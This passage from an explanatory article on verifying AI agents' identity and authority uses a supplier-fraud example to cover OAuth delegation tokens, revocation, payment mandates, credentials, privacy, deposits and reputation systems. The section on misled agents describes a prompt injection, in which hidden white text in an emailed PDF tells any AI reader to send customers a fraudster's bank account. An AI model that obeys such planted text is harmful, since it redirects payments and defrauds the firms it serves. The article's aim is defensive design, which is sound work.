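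"act": { "sub": "invoicing-agent@ledgerline.example" }
```

The first field, `sub` (subject), identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The second, `act` (actor), identifies the agent. Brightwell can now record that the agent made the change on the director's authority, and Harrow can withdraw the agent's access without locking her out. But the standard allows a server to issue a token without `act`, so Brightwell must require that field.

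South judges that OAuth works well when one organisation controls the users, the agents and the tools, but less well across organisations or when an agent keeps running for hours after its user has left. Harrow and Brightwell are separate firms, so Brightwell has to decide whether to trust Harrow's server. This is easiest to settle when Brightwell first takes Harrow on as a supplier and can record its public key.

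### A credential for one change of bank account

Suppose Harrow's agent has an everyday credential that lets it send invoices and chase late payers. Changing the bank account needs a separate one, which Harrow's server issues only after the finance director approves the new account number. The contents might be:

```
{
  "iss": "https://id.harrowvalves.example",
  "sub": "finance-director",
  "act": { "sub": "https://ledgerline.example/agents/harrow" },
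  "aud": "https://portal.brightwell.example",
  "authorization_details": [{
      "type": "change_bank_account",
      "new_account": "…4471",
      "max_payment": "GBP 50000",
      "max_uses": 1 }],
  "iat": 1796472000,
  "exp": 1796475600,
  "jti": "c81f…",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcO…" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | Brightwell's check |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Harrow issued the credential | The signature matches the key on file for Harrow |
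| `sub` and `act` | The director's role, and the agent using her authority | The request comes from that agent |
| `aud` | Only Brightwell may accept it | The address is Brightwell's own |
| `authorization_details` | The scope (one account, one use) and the limit (£50,000 per payment) | The request matches exactly |
| `iat` and `exp` | Issued at noon on 5 December 2026, expires at 1 p.m. | The time is between the two |
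| `jti` | A serial number | Harrow hasn't revoked it and nobody has used it |
| `cnf` | A hash of the agent's public key | The agent signed the request with the matching secret key |

The scope field follows an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST says was created because of concern over vague, fixed permissions. The `cnf` field prevents a thief who lacks the agent's key from using a stolen copy of the token. South recommends this protection for bank transfers and other actions that are hard to reverse.

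The fraudster with a Ledgerline account in Harrow's name now fails because Harrow never issued a credential, even though Ledgerline's signature is valid. Northgate can issue credentials to its own agents, but these prove only that Northgate authorised them, which was not in doubt. The dishonest bookkeeper also fails if the server requires the finance director's approval. If the director is dishonest, every check passes, but Harrow could make her harder to exploit or corrupt by requiring a second approver.

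None of this helps unless Brightwell refuses changes that arrive without a credential. Otherwise the fraudster simply leaves it out.

### Cancelling a credential

Suppose the director notices at 12:10 that she approved the wrong account. If Brightwell asks Harrow's server about the serial number before every change, she can revoke the credential immediately, but Brightwell can't process changes while that server is down. If Brightwell relies only on the expiry time, the credential stays usable for another 50 minutes.

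An agent that sends 20 requests a second could make 60,000 in 50 minutes. South calls revocation largely unsolved and suggests limiting how many times an authorisation can be used, as well as how long it lasts. With one use and a £50,000 cap, Harrow can lose at most £50,000 on the first payment, even if the revocation never arrives. Organisations can also send each other security warnings almost immediately through a standard called the Shared Signals Framework, if both have implemented it.

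### Signed mandates for payments

Payments pose a similar problem, because a shop or bank needs to know that a customer agreed to what an agent is buying. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as South described it in October 2025, uses signed statements called *mandates*.

Suppose Brightwell's maintenance manager tells a purchasing agent to buy 50 valve seals for no more than £2,000 by Friday. She signs an *intent mandate* that records this instruction. The agent finds the seals at Harrow for £1,840, and she signs a *cart mandate* for that exact order. If she has authorised the agent to buy without asking again, it can produce the cart mandate itself, but only when the order meets every condition in the intent mandate. In a dispute, the two records show what she asked for and what the agent bought.

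Ordinary code can check a quantity, a price and a date, but not whether the seals are "good value", and people often give agents vague instructions like that. South proposes that an AI system translate the instruction into precise limits, which the user approves and software then enforces. The translation may be wrong, and a hurried user may approve it anyway, so a valid mandate can contain terms the user didn't intend.

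AP2 also wouldn't have protected Brightwell's £48,000. A mandate proves that the payer agreed to pay. If Brightwell believes the fraudster's account belongs to Harrow, it will sign a valid mandate to pay into that account. Brightwell needs proof from the payee, which the bank-account credential provides.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how signed instructions, restricted means of payment and records could be used together, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health or housing. Software can compare the amount of a payment with a limit, but an application for housing support has no such number to check.

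### Credentials for people and firms

Brightwell has Harrow's key on file, but a customer dealing with Harrow for the first time has no copy to compare against and needs someone else to confirm that the key is Harrow's.

A *verifiable credential* is a signed statement about a person or organisation that the holder keeps and shows when needed. For example, a university can sign a statement that someone has a degree, and an employer can check the signature without phoning the university. European Union law requires member states to offer their citizens digital wallets for these credentials. Otsuka and colleagues note that the wallets are designed for citizens, not agents, but a citizen could use one to sign a permission for an agent.

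The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees a worldwide system of 20-character codes for organisations, called *legal entity identifiers* (LEIs). Each code leads to a public record of the organisation's legal name and address. GLEIF's digital version, the *verifiable LEI*, links the code to cryptographic keys. An issuer approved by GLEIF gives Harrow a credential after checking the firm and its representatives. Harrow can then authorise further credentials for people in particular roles, such as its finance director. When she signs the agent's permission, a stranger can trace the signatures from the agent to her, then to Harrow, and then to GLEIF.

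This is stronger evidence than an ordinary web certificate, which shows only who controls a domain name. But Northgate could register as a company and get a verifiable LEI too. The credential would prove that Northgate legally exists, but not that it bought Harrow's invoices. To confirm the purchase, Brightwell would need a statement signed by Harrow. Many small suppliers have no LEI, because the system developed around financial markets, so a buyer that demanded one would turn away honest firms.

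Methods for consumers are less developed. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on ways to tie an agent's own credential to its user, but the work is at an early stage. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents until the secure method is easy to use.

### What NIST and the IETF are working on

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked for comments in February 2026 on a possible project to demonstrate agent identity and authorisation. NIST received over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE still invites comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and describes the scope as undecided. But in September, NIST finished its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

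The project may not help Brightwell much. *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the project doesn't aim to cover external agents from untrusted sources. The project is mainly about companies controlling their own agents, where OAuth already works best.

The IETF has many proposals but little agreement. Flanagan reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026) that its OAuth group held extra online meetings in September and scheduled more for October to examine whether old assumptions still hold when agents act with little human involvement. At the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, the group met with WIMSE, which works on identifying running software. Flanagan describes a discussion there about OAuth's client identifiers, which have never clearly distinguished a program from one running copy of it. If Harrow's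 agent starts a helper to fill in a form, it is unclear whether Brightwell should treat the helper as the same client.

Another session in San Francisco, called AUDIT, covered records that trace an agent's actions back to the person who asked for them. The IETF had turned down a request for such a session in July, as the history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) shows.

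Designers also disagree about whether agents need a new protocol. Flanagan's *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026) describes two independent proposals that are both called AAuth. Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth, while Dick Hardt's is rather different and is contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation. WIMSE has taken up AIMS, a draft that combines existing standards. When Otsuka and colleagues reviewed AIMS in April, its security sections were unfinished. Until one format is widely adopted, a credential like Harrow's will work only between firms that have agreed on it in advance.

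### When a genuine agent has been misled

Suppose a fraudster emails Harrow a PDF that looks like a notice from its bank. The PDF contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system reading it to give all the firm's customers a new account number. Harrow's agent reads the hidden text while processing the day's mail and sends Brightwell the fraudster's account number.

Identity checks can't catch prompt injection, because the agent is who it claims to be. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they read as one stream of text, and a signature on the outgoing request doesn't show which part of that text led to it.

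What the credential says still matters a great deal:

| Check | Fraudster's own Ledgerline agent | Harrow's misled agent, allowed to change any bank details | Harrow's misled agent, allowed to enter one approved account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledgerline's signature | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Harrow's credential | Missing | Pass | Pass |
| Account matches the credential | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare | Fail |

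The narrow credential lets Brightwell stop the fraud without knowing that anyone attacked the agent. SpruceID, which sells digital credentials, argued to NIST that a firm boundary on an agent's powers limits the damage even if an injection succeeds. Ordinary code has to enforce the boundary, because a second hidden message could persuade Brightwell's own agent to skip the comparison.

Such checks do not stop a hijacked agent from misusing the permission it has, although Loosemore's briefing presents them as protection whether or not someone has hijacked the agent. An agent that may pay any bill under £500 can pay a fraudster £499, and can do so repeatedly unless its daily total is also capped.

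### Asking again

For larger amounts, the receiver can ask for *fresh confirmation*. Brightwell contacts the finance director directly, using details it already has, and shows her the account number the agent submitted.

An OAuth-related standard called CIBA can send such a request to her phone while the agent continues other work. The agent can attach a message explaining what it wants, which South welcomes. But the message is a weakness if the agent has been misled, because the agent may write that the bank has merged and the change is routine. The screen should therefore show the number from Brightwell's records, and the director should compare it with Harrow's actual account, not with the PDF.

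People who get too many approval requests stop reading them. South describes an advertising agent that turns a single instruction into hundreds of separate actions in seconds. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve". Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with agents.

As with Brightwell's phone calls to suppliers, asking the director is worthwhile only if the fraud it prevents costs more, on average, than the interruption. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a misled agent, she notices 80% of these requests when asked, and each interruption costs £2. Brightwell should then ask only when more than £2,500 is at stake. For the £48,000 invoice, asking prevents an average loss of about £38. If constant prompts make her less attentive and she notices only 20%, the threshold rises to £10,000. Asking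 about small payments therefore makes asking about large ones less effective.

South and NIST both describe alternatives to constant prompts. The user can approve a plan or a set of limits in advance, and the system prompts the user again only when a request looks unusual. This works well for invoices, which are similar to one another, but less well for open-ended tasks in which nearly everything is new.

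### Receipts and delays

A *receipt* is a message to the principal describing what the receiver did in the principal's name. If Brightwell sends one to the director and waits two days before paying into the new account, she has time to object. Without the delay, she may only learn that the money has gone. The receipt also has to go somewhere the agent can't reach, because an agent with access to her mailbox could delete it.

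Receipts and logs also help to assign blame. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST that logs must distinguish what the human intended from what the agent did. Naming the agent in the log is not enough. Guidance covered by Enterprise Security Tech warns that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the audit log. To discover the injection, Harrow would also have to keep a copy of what the agent had read.

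### Agents that delegate to other agents

Harrow's agent might pass the job of filling in Brightwell's form to a specialist agent run by another company. That agent might use a third one to get through the login page. Brightwell would then receive a request from an agent that Harrow has never heard of.

Token exchange can record such a chain by placing one `act` field inside another, with the current agent outermost. But under the standard, receivers must base access decisions only on the main fields and the current agent, and treat the earlier agents as background information. Brightwell can see who passed the job to whom, but the list alone doesn't prove that each agent stayed within the permission it had received.

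For that, each step should only be able to narrow the permission. If Harrow grants a set of permissions *P*, and each agent along the way adds a restriction *R*, the last agent may do only what all of them allow:

*P* ∩ *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

In the simplest arrangement, every agent asks Harrow's server for a narrower token before passing the job on. Harrow keeps control, but each step takes time and depends on the server. Another kind of token, the *macaroon*, lets an agent add restrictions by itself. It uses a keyed hash *H*, which is easy to compute with the key and impractical to reverse:

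*s*₀ = *H*(Harrow's secret key, serial number)
*s*₁ = *H*(*s*₀, "only at Brightwell")
*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "only until 12:30")

The agent passes on the serial number, the two restrictions and *s*₂. The next agent can use *s*₂ as a key to add a third restriction, but it can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which it can't work out from *s*₂. Harrow can check the result by repeating the calculation from the start, but Brightwell can't because it lacks Harrow's secret key. A newer format called *Biscuit* uses public-key signatures instead, so Brightwell can check the whole chain itself.

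These formats make cancellation harder. Harrow may not know which agents hold copies, because an agent that adds a restriction offline has no reason to tell anyone. A single cancellation can disable every copy if Brightwell checks the original serial number with Harrow before acting, but then the check is no longer offline.

Authority is also harder to check between companies. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an individual's draft submitted to the IETF, notes that the receiving firm has to judge authority that came from another firm's system, usually without any agreement between the two about that kind of request. The rule that permissions may only shrink often depends on the issuer's policy, which an outsider can't verify. Older systems can also break the chain of delegation. In a reply to the AUDIT proposal, Sweeney (2026) asked how delegation should work when one step uses a cookie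 or an API key. If the specialist agent logs in to Brightwell with a shared key, Brightwell sees only the key and not the delegations that came before it.

Even if every link in a chain of agents is perfectly verified, a longer chain gives a fraudster more agents to mislead. If each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of reading and obeying a hidden instruction, the chance that at least one agent in a chain of five does so is about one in 200. Narrowing the permission at each step limits what the last agent can do, but an agent in the middle can still choose the wrong action among those it is allowed to take.

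### The privacy objection

Credentials that name the principal at every website would make people easy to track. A shop, an airline and a clinic that received the same identifier could combine their records. Flanagan worries that tracking through agents will be worse than ordinary web tracking, because a delegation can reveal what someone is trying to do and under what constraints.

The limits that make a credential safer can also reveal more to whoever reads it. If Harrow can see that the manager's mandate allows up to £2,000, Harrow has little reason to offer the seals for £1,840.

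*Selective disclosure* lets the holder of a credential show some parts of it and hide others. The issuer combines each statement in the credential with a random number, hashes each combination, and signs the list of hashes. To reveal a statement, the holder shows it with its random number, and the receiver checks that their hash is on the signed list. Without the random numbers, the receiver could find a hidden price limit by hashing every likely amount and comparing the results with the list.

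This hides the statements but not the signature. The signature is the same wherever the holder shows it, so two shops could compare signatures and discover that they share a customer. To prevent this, the issuer can provide a batch of single-use credentials, though that requires issuing and storing many more. *Zero-knowledge proofs* can show that a valid credential exists and that £1,840 is within its limit without revealing the credential or the limit. South considers them promising but says that fitting them into existing identity standards and regulations remains a significant challenge.

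A second reply is for the issuer to give each receiver a *different identifier* for the same person. The issuer can compute each one by hashing a secret together with the person's account number and the receiver's name. The shop can then recognise a returning customer, but the airline can't connect its identifier to the shop's. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to websites, already has this option.

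Using a different identifier for each company protects dishonest customers too. A shop that catches a fraudster can't tell an airline which customer to watch for, because the two companies have no identifier in common. A fraudster who can get a new account from the issuer also gets a new set of identifiers, unless the issuer limits each person to one credential. The issuer can link all of a customer's identifiers, which makes it an attractive target for thieves and governments. Customers also lose much of the protection if they give both companies the same delivery address or card number.

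Privacy also conflicts with the records that the AUDIT organisers want. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) describes a trail from which an investigator could reconstruct every step from the user's intent to the final action, including each delegation. Anyone else who obtained the trail could do the same. Each company could instead keep its own part and hand it over only in a dispute, but investigations would then take longer and would fail if one company in the chain had deleted its records or refused to cooperate.

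Harrow needs to conceal less than a private traveller does, because it wants Brightwell to know which firm is asking. Its credential gives the finance director's role but not her name, which Harrow can keep in its own records in case someone disputes the change.

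## Deposits, vetted credentials and track records

Northgate's agent can prove that Northgate authorised it, but Brightwell still doesn't know whether Northgate is honest. If Brightwell blocks Northgate for fraud, the owner can return the next day as Southgate Receivables, with a new domain and new keys, for a few pounds. If new identities were more expensive, a fraudster would have to pay that higher price again after every block, whereas an honest firm would pay it once and keep its identity for years.

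### What a new identity has to cost

Suppose a spammer makes one cent per message and receivers block an identity after 10,000 messages. Each identity then earns $100, so the spammer loses money if a new identity costs more than that. An honest sender pays the same price, but if it sends a million messages under one identity, $100 comes to a hundredth of a cent per message.

In general, if an imitator gains *g* per message and can send *n* messages before receivers block it, an identity must cost more than *ng*. Faster blocking therefore makes identities cheaper for honest senders too:

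| Messages before blocking | Identity must cost more than | Cost per message for a sender of 1,000,000 | Cost per message for a sender of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1,000 | 0.1 cents | $2 |
| 10,000 | $100 | 0.01 cents | 20 cents |
| 1,000 | $10 | 0.001 cents | 2 cents |

The last column shows that the burden falls more heavily on small firms. A firm that sends 500 messages in its lifetime has few messages to spread the price across.

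These prices are also high enough only if receivers share what they learn. If 50 receivers each block the spammer after 1,000 messages without telling one another, the spammer can send 50,000 messages from one identity, so the identity has to cost more than $500.

Domain names have never cost enough to discourage spammers. In *Spammers Skirt IP Authentication Attempts*, Kulawiec (2004) described a group that sold pirated software and had used up a new domain every 24 to 48 hours for months. Identifying one of its domains as a spammer's was little help, because the group would switch to another within a day or two.

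Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives a similar rule for a seller who can cheat its customers and reopen under a new name. A seller that cheats saves *e*, the cost of making a good product, but has to spend *A* in the next period to establish a new name. The seller values a pound in the next period at *δ* pounds today, so cheating doesn't pay if *δA* > *e*, or *A* > *e*/*δ*. If cheating saves £30 and *δ* is 0.9, a new name must cost more than £33.33. Cabral treats this spending as advertising, but selling at a loss for the first few periods would work equally well, because the money doesn't have to buy anything useful.

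An identity would have to cost much more to deter invoice fraud. If one in 100 requests to redirect £48,000 succeeds, and receivers block the sender after ten attempts, each identity is worth an average of £4,800 to the fraudster. Many honest suppliers would refuse to pay that much to send invoices.

### Proof of work

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that instead of paying a fee, a sender's computer should solve a puzzle for each email. Solving it might take ten seconds, and the recipient's computer would check the answer in a hundredth of a second. The puzzle depends on the message, the time and the recipient, so a spammer can't reuse an answer. They exempted friends and other regular correspondents. They also gave a central authority a secret shortcut for solving the puzzles, so that it could solve them for legitimate bulk mailers for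 a fee.

The best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, has no central authority. The sender's computer tries numbers until one, hashed together with the recipient's address and the date, gives a result that starts with enough binary zeros. Each additional zero doubles the work. Twenty zeros take about a million attempts on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

Requiring senders to solve a computational puzzle for each email separates honest senders from spammers if solving it costs a spammer more than the email earns and costs an honest sender less than the email is worth. *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. It estimated that a spammer would want to earn about $2 a day from each computer, including $1 to cover the computer's costs. At 0.1 cents per email, a price that spammers had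 charged in the past, each computer would have to send 2,000 emails a day. To hold it to that number, the puzzle would have to take about 43 seconds.

The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. Spammers would buy fast computers, and even with puzzles designed to reduce that advantage, the slowest machines took four times as long as the fastest. An ordinary user could then send only about eight times the average number of emails.

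Spammers can also hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. With a million hijacked machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with a day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. A limit of four times the average would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending some of their email. Hourly limits would have done more harm, with a limit of 11 emails an hour affecting 13%, because many people switch on their computers shortly before writing, while a hijacked computer can solve puzzles all night. According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines had made her idea unusable.

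Others tried to rescue proof-of-work by requiring it only from strangers. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the calculations but would add many complications. Liu, in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed hard puzzles for newcomers and known spammers and easy ones for everyone else. Liu cites the security company CipherTrust, which found that about 30% of email came from addresses it had never seen and that more than 95% of this email was malicious. A hijacked computer with a good record would still get easy puzzles, but only until someone detected its first spam.

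Liu's puzzles in effect charge for each new identity through the electricity needed to solve them. They could make it expensive to try millions of stolen passwords through an AI agent, where each attempt is worth very little. But a request that has one chance in 100 of stealing £48,000 is worth £480 to a fraudster. To deter it, the puzzle would have to cost at least £480 to solve, and Harrow would have to spend that much on computing to change its own bank account. A fraudster could do the work on stolen machines.

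### Refundable deposits

A deposit costs honest senders much less, because they get it back. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond" for email. The recipient sets the amount a stranger must deposit for a message to get through, and after reading the message either returns the money or keeps it. People who already know each other need no deposit.

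Let *D* be the deposit, *h* the chance that an imitator loses it and *f* the chance that an honest sender loses it through a false accusation. As in the separating condition, *b* and *B* are the imitator's and the honest sender's gains. Ignoring interest, the deposit separates them if *hD* > *b* and *fD* < *B*, so it must lie between two values:

*b*/*h* < *D* < *B*/*f*

Suppose a fraudster gains £500 by getting through and loses the deposit 80% of the time. The deposit must be more than £625 to deter the fraudster. An honest supplier saves £40 by changing its bank details this way instead of by post. If Brightwell wrongly keeps 1% of honest suppliers' deposits, each supplier expects to lose £6.25, so using the deposit is still worthwhile. If it wrongly keeps 10%, the expected loss is £62.50 and honest suppliers go back to the post. They lose more than they save once Brightwell wrongly keeps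 more than 6.4% of their deposits.

If the deposit deters every fraudster, any deposit that Brightwell keeps was taken from an honest supplier by mistake. Brightwell's staff may wrongly see these forfeited deposits as proof that they are catching criminals.

Receivers who keep forfeited deposits also have a reason to make false accusations. Loder and colleagues show that unwanted senders pay more on average than welcome ones only if the two kinds of message differ more in value to the receiver than in maximum gain to the sender. Otherwise, a selfish receiver does better by taking money from honest senders who can afford to lose it. One remedy they discuss is to give forfeited deposits to charity, which removes the profit from a false accusation, although a competitor of Harrow's might still make one out of malice.

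The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* predicted that people would hate the system because it would be a constant source of fraud and scams. *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* (Lim, 2008) warned that hijacked computers might make it infeasible. A criminal who controls someone's computer may be able to risk the owner's money. AI agents create the same problem, since a hidden instruction that misleads Harrow's agent could make Harrow lose its deposit while the fraudster loses nothing.

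A non-refundable fee avoids disputes about who deserves to lose their money. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, saw this as an advantage online, where people often distrust central authorities. But a fee keeps out people with little money. In the paper's example, wealthy users care only a hundredth as much about each dollar as poor users do, so a fee large enough to make the wealthy behave would stop the poor from joining.

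### Why newcomers have to pay their dues

A good record can act as a deposit, because a cheat who abandons it has to build a new one. Friedman and Resnick model this as a game that pairs players at random each round. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to each name, but players can change names for free.

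A rule that one betrayal ends all cooperation for everybody could in theory prevent cheating, but one malicious player or one mistyped key would ruin the game. Under a sturdier rule, established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who must put up with it. Since a player gains 1 by cheating, coming back under a new name has to reduce the player's payoff by at least 1 on average. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds, which wastes about 5% of what full cooperation would produce. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no other stable arrangement does significantly better while names are free.

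Real newcomers face milder disadvantages. On eBay, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately. When strangers traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send first. After a girl deceived an online support group for parents of premature babies, its members began checking that newcomers really were such parents, which put some newcomers off.

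In the model, Friedman and Resnick find that starting with small trades wastes more than letting the established side profit from the newcomer, because small trades deprive both sides of business. Brightwell could therefore accept Northgate's full £48,000 claim but pay it 60 days late. At 6% interest, Northgate would lose about £470 and Brightwell would gain the same amount. The delay would also give Harrow time to object if it had never sold its invoices.

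### Bought names and fake reviews

A good record is worth money to a fraudster. Suppose receivers give established names more leeway and block them only after 100,000 messages. To a spammer who makes one cent per message, such a name is worth up to $1,000. An owner who is about to close the business may sell the name for less. Friedman and Resnick cite an economic model in which less skilled sellers buy names from better ones, which weakens reputation but doesn't make it worthless.

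Receivers can reset a firm's track record if they learn that the firm has changed owners. Someone who steals Harrow's key leaves no such sign. Brightwell can let Harrow's six good years speed up ordinary orders, but it should check a change of bank account as carefully as it would for a newer supplier, because a thief would exploit Harrow's good record.

Records can also be misleadingly good. eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback after bad trades, which they apparently avoided for fear of getting a negative comment in return.

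If reviewers can easily create new names, one person can also post reviews under many of them. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups. The products' average ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews grew, which suggests that the products that benefited were mostly low-quality.

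Accepting reviews only from paying customers gives limited protection against fake reviews. An operator whose agents hire one another for £10 gets the £10 back and loses only the payment fee. If the fee is 3%, a thousand reviews cost £300. Brightwell would be safer counting only reviews from firms it already knows, but most new agents would then have no reviews that count.

### One identity per person

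Friedman and Resnick's other solution is to give each person a single identifier for each community. The person could use a false name but could never replace it. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that misbehaviour online usually results from disposable identities, not from anonymity itself. They suggest issuing each person one virtual identity at in-person gatherings.

With a *blind signature*, the issuer can sign a person's chosen name without seeing it. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. Alice writes her chosen name on a sheet, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The issuer checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the envelope too, and the carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet. Alice then opens the envelope and takes out the signed name. In the digital version, she multiplies her new public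 key by a random number before the issuer signs it and removes the random number afterwards. She should wait before using the name, or the issuer could guess that the newest name belongs to the latest applicant.

One-per-person credentials could be very useful with AI agents, because agents are much easier to create than people. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* assumes that attackers can register valid agent identities and copy models at negligible cost. If each agent must show that it belongs to someone with a one-per-person credential, a website can block all of a fraudster's agents at once, even if there are 1,000. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes such credentials, with a different pseudonym for each website.

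The rule limits how many identities a person can have but doesn't show that the person is honest. A fraudster can also pay other people for their credentials. If someone will rent theirs out for £20, a new identity costs £20, and the earlier calculation applies. Friedman and Resnick expected people to guard credentials that also served as their true identity, since lending one would put much more than £20 at risk.

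False accusations do more damage under this rule. A supplier that loses a £625 deposit can put up another, but a person wrongly banned under their only identity can't start again. Appeals or temporary bans would reduce the harm, though a one-month ban would let a fraudster return twelve times a year. Companies need a different rule, because one person can register many of them.

### Do vetted badges work?

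Brightwell could leave the vetting to someone else and trust any agent with a badge. This helps only if honest applicants get the badge more often than dishonest ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested this on seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman compared the member lists of two issuers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites, signed up for their emails and installed their downloads.

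| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor rated untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as one without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' own assessments. It reportedly withdrew only two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change at any site. Its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year.

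BBBOnLine examined its applicants more thoroughly, and Edelman credits this for its better result. But its figure is based on three untrustworthy sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, his estimate was reversed. The programme later closed to new applicants, so careful vetting may also have been hard to sell.

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes rated sites too harshly. It added that two of the four bad members Edelman had named were no longer in its programme, and that a third had never been certified and was listed by mistake. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor also penalised some practices that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending hundreds of emails, but visitors who took the seal as a sign of a well-run site would have cared about those practices.

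In a further sign of weak vetting, the US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe settled the case for $200,000 (FTC, 2015), less than $200 for each check it allegedly skipped.

*Extended validation certificates* had stricter vetting. A certificate authority confirmed that a company legally existed, and browsers showed the company's name beside the web address. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company in Kentucky called Stripe, Inc, the same name as the well-known payments company, and obtained a certificate for it. The registration and certificate cost him $177 in total. The authority had checked the facts correctly, but companies in different states can have the same legal name.

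Few people seem to have noticed the names anyway. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, removed them for some users of Google's Chrome browser in a very large field experiment, and most measures of behaviour didn't change. In surveys, they also tested 14 designs for displaying names and addresses, and none significantly improved people's understanding of whose login page they were seeing. Chrome moved the names out of the address bar that year.

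Twitter's blue tick used to mean that staff had confirmed who was behind a prominent account. In November 2022, the company began selling the tick for about $8 a month with almost no vetting. Within days, an account posing as the drug maker Eli Lilly announced free insulin, and Twitter suspended the sales. Readers noticed the tick and believed it still had its old meaning, while an impostor risked losing only $8 and having to open a new account.

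Verified logos in email use a standard called BIMI. To get a blue tick in Gmail, a company needs a certificate showing that it owns the logo as a registered trademark, and its domain must enforce DMARC. In June 2023, weeks after Gmail introduced the ticks, a scam email arrived with UPS's logo and a tick. The certificate was genuine, but the scammer had used a shared mail service to get the message through on SPF alone. Google responded by requiring a DKIM signature. A missing logo is also a poor warning, because many honest firms don't have a verified one.

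| Badge | Vetting | Receivers | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe's seal | Weak | Some apparently trusted it | Very rarely applied |
| Extended validation | Accurate, but names weren't unique | Mostly ignored it | Loss of the certificate |
| Twitter's paid tick | Almost none at first | Noticed it and believed it | Loss of a cheap account |
| Gmail's verified logo | Strict for the logo, too loose for the message | Effect on their behaviour unclear | Little for a scammer using another firm's logo |

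Extended validation was useless because people didn't pay attention to it. An AI agent can avoid this problem with ordinary code, as it can with lookalike domains, for instance by comparing the company's registration number with the one on file. But code can't make up for weak vetting, and an agent that accepts every badge automatically may be easier to exploit than a person who ignores them all.

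### Registries, collateral and liability for agents

Several proposals would list AI agents in public registries where receivers could look them up. One of them, ERC-8004, would use the Ethereum blockchain for registries of agents' identities and of feedback about the agents. Its designers acknowledge that attackers can use fake identities to inflate an agent's reputation, and they expect receivers to decide which reviewers to believe. Such a registry makes records easy to find without making new identities expensive.

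*Who is the 'I' in AI?* proposes tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance and holding a human owner responsible for them. It argues that settling disputes by voting is too slow for automated finance, where a single bad decision can empty a fund immediately. Collateral is a more reliable form of the penalty in Fearon's model, because the money has already been set aside when someone catches the imitator.

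The amount of collateral should depend on what the agent can do. If a fraudster would gain £48,000 and lose the collateral 80% of the time, the collateral must be more than £60,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If Brightwell limits the first payment to £500, just over £625 is enough. But the same collateral can't protect 100 firms, because an agent that takes £500 from each of them on the same day gets £50,000. The registry would have to track how much each agent could steal in total, and raise the collateral or refuse further business when that total reaches the most the collateral can deter.

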